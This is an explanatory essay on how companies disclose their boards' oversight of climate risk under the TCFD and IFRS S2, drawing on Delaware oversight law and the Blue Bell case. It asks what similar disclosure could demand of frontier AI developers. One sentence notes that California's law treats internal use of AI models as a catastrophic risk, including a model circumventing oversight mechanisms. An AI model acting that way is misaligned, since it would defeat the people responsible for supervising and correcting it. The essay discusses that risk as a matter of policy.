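# Board oversight disclosure: what climate reporting asks of companies and what AI developers could be asked

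## Boards, committees and the climate reporting framework

A board oversight disclosure is a company's public statement about how its directors supervise a particular risk. It covers which body is responsible, what managers report to that body, what it may decide and what it did. In 2017 an international task force recommended that companies publish such statements about climate change, and several governments have since added the recommendation to their own rules. The same questions make sense for companies that train the most capable AI models, where a small group of people can decide to build or release something that the company's own policy identifies as a possible cause of catastrophe.

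In both climate reporting and disclosure by AI developers, it is hard to tell how much an outsider can learn from a company's account of its own oversight. The company chooses the wording, and readers cannot check it against what happens in the boardroom.

### Directors and managers

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware. The state's *General Corporation Law* requires that either the board of directors manage the company or other people manage it "under the direction of" the board. Large companies use the second arrangement. Directors are individuals who meet from time to time and act by majority vote, and in a large listed company most of them usually work elsewhere. Management means the chief executive and the other officers, who work at the company every day.

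The division of labor between boards and managers varies, but the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015), which governments revised in 2023, gives the standard version. The board guides strategy, approves budgets, decides how much risk the company will accept, and hires and, when necessary, replaces the chief executive, while managers do the rest. In some countries, a supervisory board of outsiders sits above a management board of executives. Others, including the United States, have a single board that can include both outsiders and executives, so the chief executive may sit on the board that supervises his or her work. The OECD considers it good practice for someone other than the chief executive to chair the board.

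Under Delaware's default rule, holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director without giving a reason. The main exception is a company that staggers its directors' terms. The certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, can change the default arrangements by letting one class of shares elect particular directors, giving one director more votes than another, or giving some of the board's powers to other people.

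*Decision authority* is the power to approve, stop or reverse a particular act, such as a product launch. *Control rights* are the rights to appoint, remove, outvote or abolish the body that holds decision authority. A board with an undisputed right to block a launch may be unable to use it in practice if a single shareholder can replace the directors the following week.

### Committees

A board committee is a smaller group of directors that the board assigns part of its work. Common committees cover audit, executive pay and nominations. Financial companies commonly need a risk committee as well, and some boards have added a sustainability committee whose work includes climate.

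Delaware law lets a board give a committee nearly all of its powers, but the committee cannot change the bylaws or approve matters that the statute reserves for a shareholder vote. The OECD describes a more limited arrangement, in which committees have "monitoring and advisory roles" and the whole board stays responsible for the decisions. Both kinds of committee exist, so when a company announces a committee for some risk, the announcement alone doesn't show whether the committee can stop anything or only comment on it.

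Companies also use the word "committee" for groups of managers and for panels of outside advisers, neither of which is a board committee in the statute's sense. The members of a managers' committee may well report to the executive whose plan they are reviewing. An AI company's reference to a "safety committee" therefore means very little until the reader knows whether directors, managers or outsiders sit on it.

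Any committee of outsiders depends on insiders for its information. The OECD notes that non-executive directors do not typically have the same access to information as key managers. It recommends giving them direct contact with people such as the internal auditor and the chief risk officer, and access to outside advice at the company's expense. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers report to them. A large company would be hard to run without such reliance, but it makes the flow of information to the board at least as important as the board's formal powers.

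### The duty to find out

Delaware's courts have developed a duty of oversight, known as the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case, which means directors cannot just wait for managers to bring them bad news. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) wrote that directors breach this duty if they completely fail to set up any system for reporting risks to them, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Both failures count as bad faith, a much more serious finding than carelessness.

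The case concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. The company recalled all its products, temporarily closed all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A shareholder sued the directors. Because the appeal came before any trial, the court had to take the shareholder's well-supported allegations as true. The account that follows consists of those allegations.

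Government inspectors had been finding sanitation failures at Blue Bell's plants since 2009. Managers received five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. The board met on January 29, 2014, nine days after an outside laboratory reported a presumptive positive from the Oklahoma plant and five days after a second one, but the minutes don't mention either. That September a manager told the directors that a recent outside sanitation audit "went well", which was the board's only discussion of food safety before the recalls began. On February 13, 2015 the company learned that Texas health officials had found listeria in its products. The board met six days later and did not discuss it. The company issued its first limited recall on February 23, and the directors heard about the problem two days later.

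In their defense, the directors pointed to employee safety manuals, company-commissioned audits, regular government inspections and management's reports to the board on "operational issues". The court accepted that these existed but found them beside the point, because they showed what managers, rather than directors, were doing. According to the shareholder, Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety, no regular time set aside for the board to discuss it, and no protocol requiring managers to pass safety reports to the board. Strine called food safety "essential and mission critical" for a company that sold essentially one product, and the court let the suit go ahead.

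Blue Bell could have published the points in its defense as an account of its safety arrangements, and every sentence would have been accurate. Readers would have been reassured, with no way of knowing that the directors had no channel for hearing about listeria.

The duty sets a low standard, though. The board must make a good faith effort to put a reasonable system in place, but it has wide discretion over the design, and courts do not judge the system's quality. Strine lists earlier suits that failed for this reason. In one, a bank had paid $50 million in connection with its employees' failures to comply with an anti-money-laundering law, but the directors won because the board had set up a compliance program and received periodic reports. In another, shareholders of General Motors sued after defects had killed customers. They lost because the company had a system for reporting risk to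 its board, and their complaint was in effect that it should have had a better one. Judges have called this possibly the hardest theory in corporate law on which to win. Readers of a disclosure that shows a committee, a schedule and a reporting line can therefore infer that the directors have probably met the legal minimum. They cannot infer that bad news reaches the directors in time, which the law mostly does not address.

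### What owners and the public can see

The Blue Bell shareholder knew what was in the minutes because he had used his right under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law to inspect the company's books and records. Boards do not publish their minutes or the papers managers send them.

In March 2025, the legislature tightened the limits on shareholders' right to inspect company records. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Holmes, Crough and colleagues, 2025) explains the changes from the perspective of lawyers who advise companies. A shareholder must act in good faith, state a proper purpose with "reasonable particularity", and ask only for records specifically related to that purpose. Shareholders ordinarily get formal documents, such as minutes, board and committee materials, and questionnaires about directors' independence. Getting emails now generally requires a "compelling need"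 and "clear and convincing evidence", a heavier burden than before. The company may black out unrelated passages and impose reasonable restrictions on confidentiality and use.

A shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing must first show a "credible basis" for suspecting it, and that standard remains low. In July 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court found a credible basis in a demand to Amazon that rested on pending lawsuits and investigations into the company's competitive practices. Another judge was willing to rely on news articles that cited anonymous sources. But this right is for people who own shares and already suspect something. Customers, people who live near a company's plant and members of the public have no equivalent right, and what a shareholder finds may stay confidential unless it surfaces in a lawsuit.

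Companies also write their minutes knowing that a court may read them. Holmes and colleagues advise companies to draft minutes carefully and keep them consistent with public disclosures, because a discrepancy can give a shareholder grounds to demand more. A company that publishes a detailed account of its oversight therefore takes on a modest legal risk if its internal records differ, while a vague account carries hardly any. This gives outsiders reason to trust specific statements somewhat more than vague ones.

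### The TCFD in outline

Climate reporting is meant to make some of this information public without a lawsuit. In 2015 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) to write voluntary recommendations for companies reporting to investors, lenders and insurers, according to Governance Intelligence's *IFRS Foundation takes over climate-related disclosure monitoring from TCFD* (2023). The recommendations came out in 2017 and contain eleven disclosures under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. The governance heading, or governance pillar, has only two disclosures, one about the board's oversight and one about management's role. In June 2023 the International Sustainability Standards Board, which belongs to the IFRS Foundation, built the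 recommendations into its own standards. The Financial Stability Board asked the foundation to take over monitoring companies' progress, and the TCFD disbanded that October, when it released its last status report. Companies can still use the original recommendations, as the IFRS Foundation (2023) noted.

### Frontier AI developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a law on AI safety and transparency, defines a frontier model by computing power so that companies can check in advance whether a model qualifies. The definition covers general-purpose models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The law puts its heavier obligations on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above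 $500 million together with their affiliates.

Most of these companies have a safety framework, a published policy on how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. The names differ (Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework, Frontier Safety Framework), but the policies usually work in a similar way. The developer describes a dangerous capability in advance, such as giving a person with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model comes close, the developer must add protections against theft of the model and misuse before going further, and is supposed to stop if it cannot make those protections good enough.

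METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The December 2025 version counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the policies set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. All twelve included something about accountability, a category METR defines by *intentions* to set up internal and external oversight.

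Somebody has to apply these policies, and a board might have a role in that. Climate risk is mostly a continuing exposure, which directors can review once or twice a year. The important choices at an AI developer are separate decisions made on particular dates, and for each one it is possible to ask who approved it, what information they had and who could have said no.

Release is the most visible of these acts, since customers get the model and outside researchers can begin to test it. The start of a large training run comes earlier. It commits a lot of money and produces a model whose abilities nobody fully knows beforehand. Some frameworks require protections during training, whatever the company's plans for release. Between training and release, the developer uses the new model internally for its own code and research, and outsiders may not know the model exists. The California law still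 treats internal use as a source of catastrophic risk in its own right, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

The remaining decision is whether to change the safety framework itself, which is easy to overlook because it looks like paperwork. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from an advocacy group that wants stricter controls on AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached agreed danger lines. Some of the companies made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Whether those changes were sensible or reckless, if managers are free to rewrite the framework, they can change the limits that the board enforces when it votes on each release.

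## What the climate governance questions ask a company to state

Under its governance pillar, the TCFD asks companies to describe (a) "the board's oversight of climate-related risks and opportunities" and (b) management's role in assessing and managing them. A company could answer both in two sentences without informing its readers, so the task force also published guidance on what an answer should contain. The current guidance is in an annex, *Implementing the Recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures* (2021), which replaced the 2017 original. The revision made substantial changes to the guidance on emissions and financial effects but did not change the governance text.

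The TCFD's guidance on governance has seven points, three about the board and four about management. The TCFD wrote that companies "should consider including" these points, which is milder than the "should describe" it mostly used for risk management. It was stricter about which companies should respond. Most information in an annual financial filing has to be material, meaning roughly that it could influence an investor's decision. The TCFD applied that test to strategy and to most metrics but not to governance, because many investors want to see the context in which a company gets its results. A company that expects climate change to barely affect it should therefore still describe its board's oversight, and should give its reasons if it doesn't.

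A company should give its answer in the annual financial filing and put it through the same internal review as the rest of the filing, by the chief financial officer, the audit committee and the board "as appropriate". This encourages care with the facts, but it also means that directors may be approving the public account of how they supervise the company.

### The board's oversight

The first point covers how, and how often, the board or its committees hear about climate issues. To answer it fully, a company has to state both the reporting channel and the frequency, for instance that the head of sustainability reports in writing to the risk committee four times a year, rather than just mention "regular updates".

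The second point is whether directors consider climate issues in their ordinary work. The TCFD lists that work as strategy, major plans of action, risk management policies, annual budgets, business plans, performance objectives, the monitoring of results, and large capital expenditures, acquisitions and divestitures. The list follows the OECD's list of a board's main functions almost word for word, and the TCFD Knowledge Hub, a website of resources for companies, links to the OECD principles. The useful items are the ones that involve money. A statement that climate affected the budget, or the price the company paid for an acquisition, is more definite than a statement that climate is part of the company's strategy, which almost any board can make, and it would be easier to catch if it were false.

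The word "whether" weakens this question because a company can answer it in one sentence by saying yes and repeating the whole list. A company that admits its board does not yet consider climate when setting the budget has also answered the question, and has probably told investors more.

The third point is how the board monitors progress against the company's climate goals and targets. The targets appear under a separate heading, "metrics and targets", so a reader has to read both sections to see what the directors are monitoring. A good answer states which measure the board reviews, when it last did so, and whether the company was on track.

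### Management's role

Under the guidance on management, the company should first consider stating whether it has given climate duties to particular managers or management committees, whether they report to the board or one of its committees, and whether their duties include assessing climate issues, managing them, or both. Someone can assess a risk without having the authority to manage it. For example, a sustainability officer may calculate the flood risk at every site the company owns but have no say in where it builds the next one.

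The company should also consider describing the organizational structure around these people, how management hears about climate issues, and how it monitors them. Together with the first point about the board, this lets an outsider trace how information travels from the plants to the managers and from the managers to the directors. According to the shareholder's allegations, positive listeria tests at Blue Bell reached managers but not directors. A food company that answered questions like these fully and honestly would have had to describe how such information passed from managers to directors, or leave a visible gap.

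### What IFRS S2 adds and drops

*IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* (2023), from the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), is the successor to the TCFD recommendations. Paragraphs 5 to 7 cover governance. Paragraph 5 gives the purpose, which is to let investors and lenders understand the processes, controls and procedures a company uses to oversee climate risks and opportunities. Paragraph 6 contains the questions and uses the mandatory "shall disclose" rather than "should consider".

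The company must identify the body or individual responsible for oversight and explain how its terms of reference, mandates, role descriptions and related policies reflect that responsibility. A board uses terms of reference to set out a committee's purpose and powers, so this is the closest the standard comes to requiring disclosure of decision authority.

The ISSB asks how the responsible body determines whether suitable skills "are available or will be developed", but not which directors have them. A company can meet the requirement by describing an annual skills review, without stating that anyone on the board knows about climate.

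The company must also explain how the body takes climate into account when overseeing strategy, major transactions and risk management, including whether it has considered trade-offs. Climate measures often cost money now and pay off later, if at all, and a board that has never discussed such a trade-off may not have discussed climate seriously. But the company again has to say only whether the body considered trade-offs, not which ones or how the directors settled them.

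IFRS S2 also moves pay into the governance section. The TCFD covered pay under metrics, recommending that companies for which climate issues are material consider describing whether and how climate measures affect it. Under IFRS S2, a company explains whether and how its pay policies include climate measures when it describes how the board oversees targets. The ISSB also adds a question about the controls and procedures management uses to support oversight of climate risk, and how they fit with the company's other internal functions.

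The list no longer includes annual budgets and business plans, and it has no separate point for the organizational structure or for how management gets its information.

| Subject | TCFD guidance | IFRS S2, by the ISSB |
|---|---|---|
| Force of the wording | "Should consider including" | "Shall disclose" |
| Responsible body | No separate point | Identify the body or individual |
| Mandate | No separate point | Explain how terms of reference, role descriptions and policies cover climate |
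| Skills | No separate point | Explain how the body judges whether skills are available or will be developed |
| Information for the board | Process and frequency | How and how often |
| Board decisions | Whether directors consider climate in strategy, plans, risk policies, budgets, objectives, capital spending and acquisitions | How the body takes climate into account in strategy, major transactions and risk management, and whether it has considered trade-offs |
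| Targets | How the board monitors progress | How the body oversees the setting of targets and monitors progress |
| Pay | Under metrics, where climate is material | Whether and how pay policies include climate measures |
| Responsible managers | Whether managers or committees have climate duties, and whether they report to the board | Whether a particular manager or committee has the role, and who supervises them in what way |
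| Structure | Describe it | No separate point |
| Information for management | How managers hear about climate issues and monitor them | Part of a general description of processes |
| Controls | No separate point | Whether management uses them, and how they fit with other functions |

Under paragraph 7, companies should avoid duplication. If the same committee oversees climate, water and labor conditions in the same way, the company should write one combined account. This shortens the report, but it makes it easier for a company to describe its sustainability governance in general terms without saying what the committee does about climate.

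IFRS S2 also excludes climate risks and opportunities that could not reasonably be expected to affect the company's prospects. A company that honestly concludes that none of its climate risks or opportunities meet that test can skip the governance questions, whereas the TCFD wanted every company to answer them.

The European Union's sustainability reporting standards ask for similar information, but about all sustainability matters. Their general governance items cover the role and expertise of a company's management and supervisory bodies, the information those bodies receive, pay, due diligence, and controls over the sustainability report. The 2023 version also asked companies to list the material impacts, risks and opportunities that these bodies or their committees addressed during the year, which is closer to a record of what directors did than anything in the TCFD guidance or IFRS S2.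 The simplification of 2025 and 2026 kept governance among the general disclosures but reduced the detail required across the standards, so anyone drafting a European report should work from the revised wording.

### Where companies have to answer

The TCFD's and ISSB's questions bind a company only where a government, regulator or stock exchange has adopted them, and as of late 2026 the requirements vary widely from place to place.

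In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) first applied its climate disclosure rules to companies with a premium listing, at the time the category with the strictest obligations. It extended them to standard listed companies for accounting periods starting on or after January 1, 2022. A covered company must state whether its disclosures are consistent with the TCFD framework and explain any gaps. An entry in the FCA's rulebook, the *TCFD Annex*, ties the rules to the October 2021 guidance, so the seven points have a place in British regulation despite their mild wording. British company law separately requires large companies to describe their governance arrangements for climate risk. In 2025 the government also published a draft British version of IFRS S2, intending to move companies onto it.

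In the European Union, the duty comes from the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive. The directive is still law, but a later simplification limited it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover, which exempted most of the companies originally due to report.

California passed its own law, SB 261, in 2023. It would require companies that do business in the state and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report on climate-related financial risk every two years, using the TCFD framework or an equivalent. The state was the first in the country to require such disclosures, as Stempel (2026) reported in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the law in November 2025, so no company has to comply at the moment. On November 9, 2026, a divided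 panel held that the whole law probably violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The ruling is preliminary, and the trial court has yet to decide the merits.

The judges' reasons are relevant to anyone writing a disclosure law on another subject. In the same decision, they let California keep requiring companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, which they treated as factual commercial information. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), they objected that SB 261 would require companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to make value judgments about how climate change should influence their business. They also thought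 the state had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary disclosure.

Most of the information the governance questions ask for looks more like what the court allowed. A committee's name and the number of times it met are facts about a company's own past conduct. But the court blocked all of SB 261, and its reasoning doesn't guarantee that a law limited to governance facts would survive. The state would also have to show why it needs the information, and the court accepted the emissions rules partly because it saw emissions as relevant to investors' returns.

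Companies have never had to answer these questions under federal rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved climate disclosure rules on March 6, 2024, by three votes to two. The rules included questions about board oversight and management's role, though the SEC had dropped an earlier proposal on directors' climate expertise. Opponents sued within weeks, and that April the SEC suspended the rules until the courts resolved the case. In March 2025 it voted to stop defending them. That September the appeals court put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rules or resumed defending them.

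On May 29, 2026, the Commission proposed to rescind the rules entirely. The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) argues that the rules exceeded the agency's legal authority and were bad policy regardless, because they cost too much for the information they gave to some investors and did not fit an approach based on what is material to each company. Public comments were due on August 3. Until the Commission adopts a final rescission, the rules formally exist but have no effect.

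Under older rules, a company must still disclose climate matters that are material to its business, for example as risk factors or legal proceedings, according to the law firm Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). Another long-standing SEC rule requires public companies to describe the board's role in overseeing risk in general. An American company may therefore have to say that its board oversees risk and that climate change is one of its risks, without having to say whether the board oversees climate risk.

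### A weak answer and a full answer

Suppose an invented cement maker has to describe its board's oversight of climate risk. Cement production releases a lot of carbon dioxide, so its investors have good reason to read the answer. A weak version might look like this:

> The Board has overall responsibility for climate-related risks and opportunities. It receives regular updates from management and treats sustainability as integral to our long-term strategy. It is committed to our net zero ambition and monitors progress closely.

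The answer mentions all three TCFD points about the board, so it would pass a check that looks only for each topic. "Regular updates" corresponds to the point about information but gives no process or frequency. "Long-term strategy" picks the item that is easiest to claim from the list of board decisions and leaves out budgets and capital spending. "Monitors progress closely" gives no measure, date or result. Under IFRS S2, the answer identifies the responsible body but omits terms of reference, skills, trade-offs and pay. It is also boilerplate that a bank or an airline could publish unchanged.

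The full version below answers the same question. The right-hand column shows which points each part meets.

| What the company writes | Points it meets |
|---|---|
| The audit and risk committee, which consists of four non-executive directors, supervises climate risk under section 5 of its terms of reference. The full board decides on climate targets and on any investment above €50 million. | ISSB: responsible body and mandate |
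| The head of sustainability sends the committee a written report each quarter on emissions at every plant, carbon prices and flood risk. The committee discussed the report at all four of its meetings this year. The full board held one session on climate, in October. | TCFD and ISSB: how, and how often, directors receive information |
| Our annual budget includes a carbon price of €90 a tonne. In June the board approved a new kiln for €140 million. It had compared the kiln with a cheaper repair, and it accepted a lower return over ten years in exchange for lower emissions. | TCFD: budgets and capital spending. ISSB: strategy and trade-offs |
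| In October the board reviewed our target of cutting emissions per tonne of cement by 25% between 2020 and 2030. The cut so far is 9%, against a planned 12%, because one plant switched fuels late. The board kept the target and asked managers for a new plan by March. | TCFD and ISSB: progress against targets |
| Ten percent of the chief executive's annual bonus depends on the emissions target. We paid nothing on this part for the year. | ISSB: pay |
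| The nominations committee compares directors' experience each year with a list of skills that includes carbon markets. This year it found a gap there and arranged two training sessions. | ISSB: skills |

The full answer covers only the board, so the company would still need to describe management's role separately. The full answer also takes more work to write and carries more risk for the company, because outsiders can check parts of it. They can compare the bonus with the figures in the pay report and see whether the kiln gets built. The TCFD's seven principles for effective disclosure include being "specific and complete" and "reliable, verifiable, and objective", and in this example the specific statements are also the ones a reader could verify.

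The sentence about the missed target is probably the most informative, because the company would rather not have had to write it. The governance point covers only how the board monitors progress, so "The board reviews progress against our emissions target every October" would have been enough. The size of the shortfall belongs under metrics and targets, and no governance question requires the company to say what the directors did about it.

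### What the questions never ask

Neither the TCFD guidance nor IFRS S2 asks a company to state whether its board has ever changed, delayed or refused a proposal because of climate risk. The TCFD asks whether directors consider climate risk, and the ISSB asks how they take it into account. A board that has approved every management proposal can answer both questions truthfully and in full. Even the cement maker's account of its kiln doesn't show whether the directors insisted on the expensive option against advice or approved what the managers recommended.

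The stated aim of the TCFD's governance section helps explain the omission. The information is meant to help readers judge whether material climate issues "receive appropriate board and management attention", which is different from showing who has the authority to decide. A committee's terms of reference may show whether it decides or only advises, if the company describes them in enough detail. The section doesn't cover control rights. Investors in an ordinary listed company can usually find out elsewhere who elects and removes the directors, but where a founder holds most of the votes, omitting this leaves an important gap in an account of climate oversight.

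The questions about information are similarly limited. They cover how reports reach the board and how often, but not what the reports contained, whether anyone independent of the responsible managers checked them, or how quickly urgent news reaches directors between meetings. A quarterly report may be adequate for carbon prices or rising sea levels, but it would be far too slow for something like the listeria findings at Blue Bell.

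Companies could reasonably object to publishing a count of refusals. Managers often find out informally what a board will accept and revise or withdraw weak proposals before a vote. A strong board might therefore refuse very little, and a count of zero would make it look passive. Directors might also speak less freely if they expected their disagreements to appear in the annual report. Asking about proposals that changed after directors raised concerns would at least partly address the first objection, and a company could answer without identifying who disagreed with whom.

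## How companies answered, and how to tell a full answer from an empty one

From 2018 to 2023, the TCFD tracked how many large companies were answering its questions. In its last count, 64% of the companies it followed disclosed their board's oversight of climate issues for fiscal year 2022, up from 39% for fiscal 2020. The share disclosing management's role rose from 23% to 44%. These *disclosure rates* measure how many companies include a given item in their reports, regardless of the quality of the disclosure.

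### What the TCFD's software counted

The TCFD's 2023 review covered more than 19,000 reports from 1,365 companies in eight industries. Reading them by hand would have taken thousands of hours, so the TCFD used software. The software split each report into paragraphs and tables and kept those that contained certain keywords or phrases. A language model trained on hand-labeled passages then classified each remaining passage by whether it matched one of the eleven recommended disclosures.

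The TCFD's review counted a company as disclosing an item if any of its reports for the year contained at least one matching paragraph. The TCFD stated that it had not designed the review to assess quality. The invented cement maker's weak answer and the full answer would almost certainly both have counted, so the statistics would have shown no difference between them.

The model recognized board oversight almost as well as trained human annotators. On test passages it scored 0.85 out of 1, against their 0.88, on a measure that combines the share of true matches found with the share of claimed matches that are right. But a company typically had four or five reports a year, each with a great many paragraphs, and under the one-paragraph rule a single false match turned a "no" into a "yes". A missed paragraph made no difference if the model caught another one. Its mistakes therefore probably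 inflated the rates somewhat.

The choice of companies matters even more. The TCFD had originally picked large companies that published in English, mostly in industries exposed to climate change. When it ran the same software on about 3,100 companies, including smaller ones, only about 42% disclosed board oversight for fiscal 2022 (an average of the regional figures, weighted by the number of companies). Even within the original group, 80% of companies worth more than $12.3 billion disclosed it, against 49% of those worth less than $3.2 billion. Technology and media companies had the lowest rate of any industry, at 43%.

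The TCFD recommended that companies disclose this information in their financial filings, but across all eleven items it was four times as likely to appear in sustainability and annual reports as in those filings.

### Why governance once looked so rare

The reported rates had been much lower a year earlier. For fiscal 2021, the TCFD reported rates of 29% for board oversight and 22% for management's role. Of the eleven items, only the resilience of a company's strategy under different climate scenarios was disclosed less often than management's role.

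The low rates of governance disclosure were odd, because the TCFD wanted this information from every company and describing a committee is much easier than producing a scenario analysis. Nearly three quarters of the roughly 200 companies that answered a TCFD survey rated both governance items very or relatively easy to disclose. The TCFD (2022) suggested that staff might have had trouble getting directors and senior managers to support publication, or that the software might have missed relevant text.

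The evidence suggests that new software caused most of the jump in the governance percentages in the TCFD's 2023 report. In its 2021 report, the TCFD had acknowledged that a stricter method of identifying climate-specific language had lowered those percentages. The software's effect is easiest to see where two status reports cover the same fiscal year.

| Fiscal year | Board oversight, earlier count | Board oversight, later count |
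|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 24% (2020 report) | 13% (2022 report) |
| 2020 | 25% (2022 report) | 39% (2023 report) |

The group of companies also changed between the 2022 and 2023 reports, but only 69 of 1,434 companies dropped out, too few to explain why the rate for fiscal 2020 rose by 14 percentage points from one report to the next. The TCFD warned readers not to compare the two reports directly. Comparing the 29% for fiscal 2021 in the first report with the 64% for fiscal 2022 in the second would make it look as if board disclosure more than doubled in a year. The rise of 25 points over two years is more reliable because the same program was used on the same companies' reports.

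The choice of documents may also have lowered the rates. American public companies describe their boards mainly in the proxy statement, which they send to shareholders before the annual meeting. The TCFD's list of documents includes financial filings, annual and integrated reports, sustainability reports and other climate reports, but does not mention proxy statements. An American company that described its board's climate role only in its proxy statement could easily have been counted as not disclosing it.

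This gap probably kept some companies from getting a "yes", but it cannot be the main reason for the low rates. The 2023 list has the same gap, yet the new software found that 65% of North American companies disclosed board oversight, close to Europe's 71%. For fiscal 2021, the old software had found 24% in North America and 42% in Europe.

The figure was different again when human analysts at Vigeo Eiris, an affiliate of the credit rating company Moody's, reviewed almost 3,000 companies between April 2019 and June 2020. Only 11% disclosed any of the governance elements the TCFD recommends, the TCFD reported in 2020. Just 8% of European companies and 7% of North American ones disclosed climate change as a factor in their financial planning, which is close to what the TCFD asks about budgets.

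### When almost everyone says yes

More recent counts are higher, though their measures differ slightly. According to OECD figures in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Corporate Sustainability* (2025), companies that make up 70% of the world's stock market value reported board oversight of climate issues in 2024, up from 53% in 2022. Because these figures are weighted by market value, a few giant companies heavily influence them. Companies that consider climate change a financially material risk made up only 65% of market value, so some boards apparently oversee a risk that their company does not regard as material. That is consistent with the TCFD's advice, but it is also what one would expect if board oversight is easy to claim.

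The IFRS Foundation, which took over the monitoring, found that 70% of European companies disclosed board oversight, according to Board Agenda's *Environmental risks get sidelined in corporate reporting* (2024). By then, about 1,000 companies worldwide had referred to the ISSB standards in their reporting.

Rates are higher still when companies fill in a form. CDP, a nonprofit, collects environmental data through a long questionnaire, and many of its questions now match IFRS S2. In an analysis of 10,413 company responses from 2025, CDP (2026) found that 88% covered all the matching governance questions, up from 85% the year before. Only 31% covered all the questions on metrics. These companies had agreed to take part, and a blank on a form is much more obvious than a missing paragraph in a 200-page report, so the 88% is weak evidence about companies in general. The gap between governance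 and metrics is still informative, since a company can describe its committees without measuring anything.

Climate Action 100+ is a group of more than 600 investors that presses the largest corporate emitters to cut emissions and improve their governance. Its 2025 benchmark assessed 164 of these "focus companies". *Progress Update 2025* (Climate Action 100+, 2025) reports that about 91% had disclosed evidence that the board oversees the management of climate risk. The rate was 90% in March 2022 and 92% that October, according to Scoop's *Latest Climate Action 100+ Assessment Of Global Corporate Emitters*, so it barely changed in three years. Over the same period, investors kept finding large gaps in other areas, including whether companies' capital spending matched their climate goals.

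In April 2026 Climate Action 100+ (2026) announced a shorter framework for the benchmark and a partnership with the World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies, to strengthen its assessment of climate governance. The investors planned to add the Alliance's assessments in October 2026, according to their *Company Review and Redress Process*. Results under the new framework may not be comparable with earlier ones.

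Climate Engagement Canada, a similar investor initiative, also scores the companies it engages with. In its 2025 benchmark, every company disclosed that its board oversees climate risk, but only nine (23%) disclosed that they had assessed the board's competence to do so.

Suppose an investor picks two of these companies at random and wants to know which governs climate risk better. The oversight question doesn't help, because every company answered yes. The competence question distinguishes the two when one belongs to the nine and the other doesn't, which happens a little over a third of the time. In general, if a share *p* of companies answers yes, a yes-or-no question distinguishes about 2*p*(1 − *p*) of all pairs. This reaches its maximum of about half when half the companies answer yes.

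| Question | Companies answering yes | Pairs it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Board oversight, TCFD review, fiscal 2022 | 64% | 46% |
| All governance questions, CDP, 2025 | 88% | 21% |
| Board oversight, Climate Action 100+, 2025 | 91% | 16% |
| Board oversight, Canadian benchmark, 2025 | 100% | 0% |
| Board's competence assessed, Canadian benchmark, 2025 | 23% | 35% |

Differences in companies' answers don't necessarily show which companies are better. In the TCFD's group, for example, answers about board oversight varied partly with company size. On the question about directors' competence, a company that assessed its directors but didn't publish the fact looks the same as one that never assessed them. The answers also don't show whether knowledgeable directors make any difference to emissions.

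Still, the competence question has one clear advantage over the oversight question, because a company must carry out an assessment before it can honestly answer yes. Under Delaware law and similar laws, the board is already responsible for overseeing the whole business, so any company can truthfully say that its board oversees climate risk even if the directors have spent no time on it.

When every company discloses board oversight, a benchmark that awards points for it gives them all the same points, though the question probably did separate companies when few of them answered it. Investors who worked for years to get these disclosures could still fairly call the 100% rate a success, because a public statement gives shareholders something to hold directors to.

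Disclosure about AI may be following the same pattern. Deloitte's *Corporate reporting insights 2026* (2026), a survey of British annual reports, found that 96% of companies mention AI and 80% discuss board-level governance. Most of these companies use AI rather than build frontier models. The survey also found that 89% of boards had discussed climate, but only 41% of companies made the more specific disclosure that their board oversees sustainability assurance, the independent checking of sustainability information.

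### What closer reading found

The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees audit and the country's corporate governance code, reviewed climate disclosure in 2020. It concluded that reporting "needs to improve to meet the expectations of investors", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *TCFD Reporting in the UK* (2021). It also found little evidence that bringing climate into governance had influenced companies' business models or strategies. A company could have a committee, a reporting line and a responsible executive and still run the business much as before.

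In 2022 the FCA assessed the first disclosures under its climate rule for premium listed companies. Companies judge for themselves whether their disclosures are consistent with the TCFD recommendations, and some claimed consistency for disclosures that contained very little. In a companion review, the FRC gave examples of better practice and asked companies for more specific and balanced reporting. Both regulators read only the disclosures, so they could not see what the boards did.

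Regulators can read only a few reports this closely. Researchers have tried to measure vagueness on a larger scale with ClimateBERT, a language model further trained on climate-related text. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2022), in *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking*, used it to analyze reports from companies that had publicly supported the TCFD. They concluded that the support was mostly "cheap talk", an economist's term for statements a speaker can make without giving anything up. Companies favored reporting on governance and risk management over strategy and metrics, where a reader might learn something about their financial prospects.

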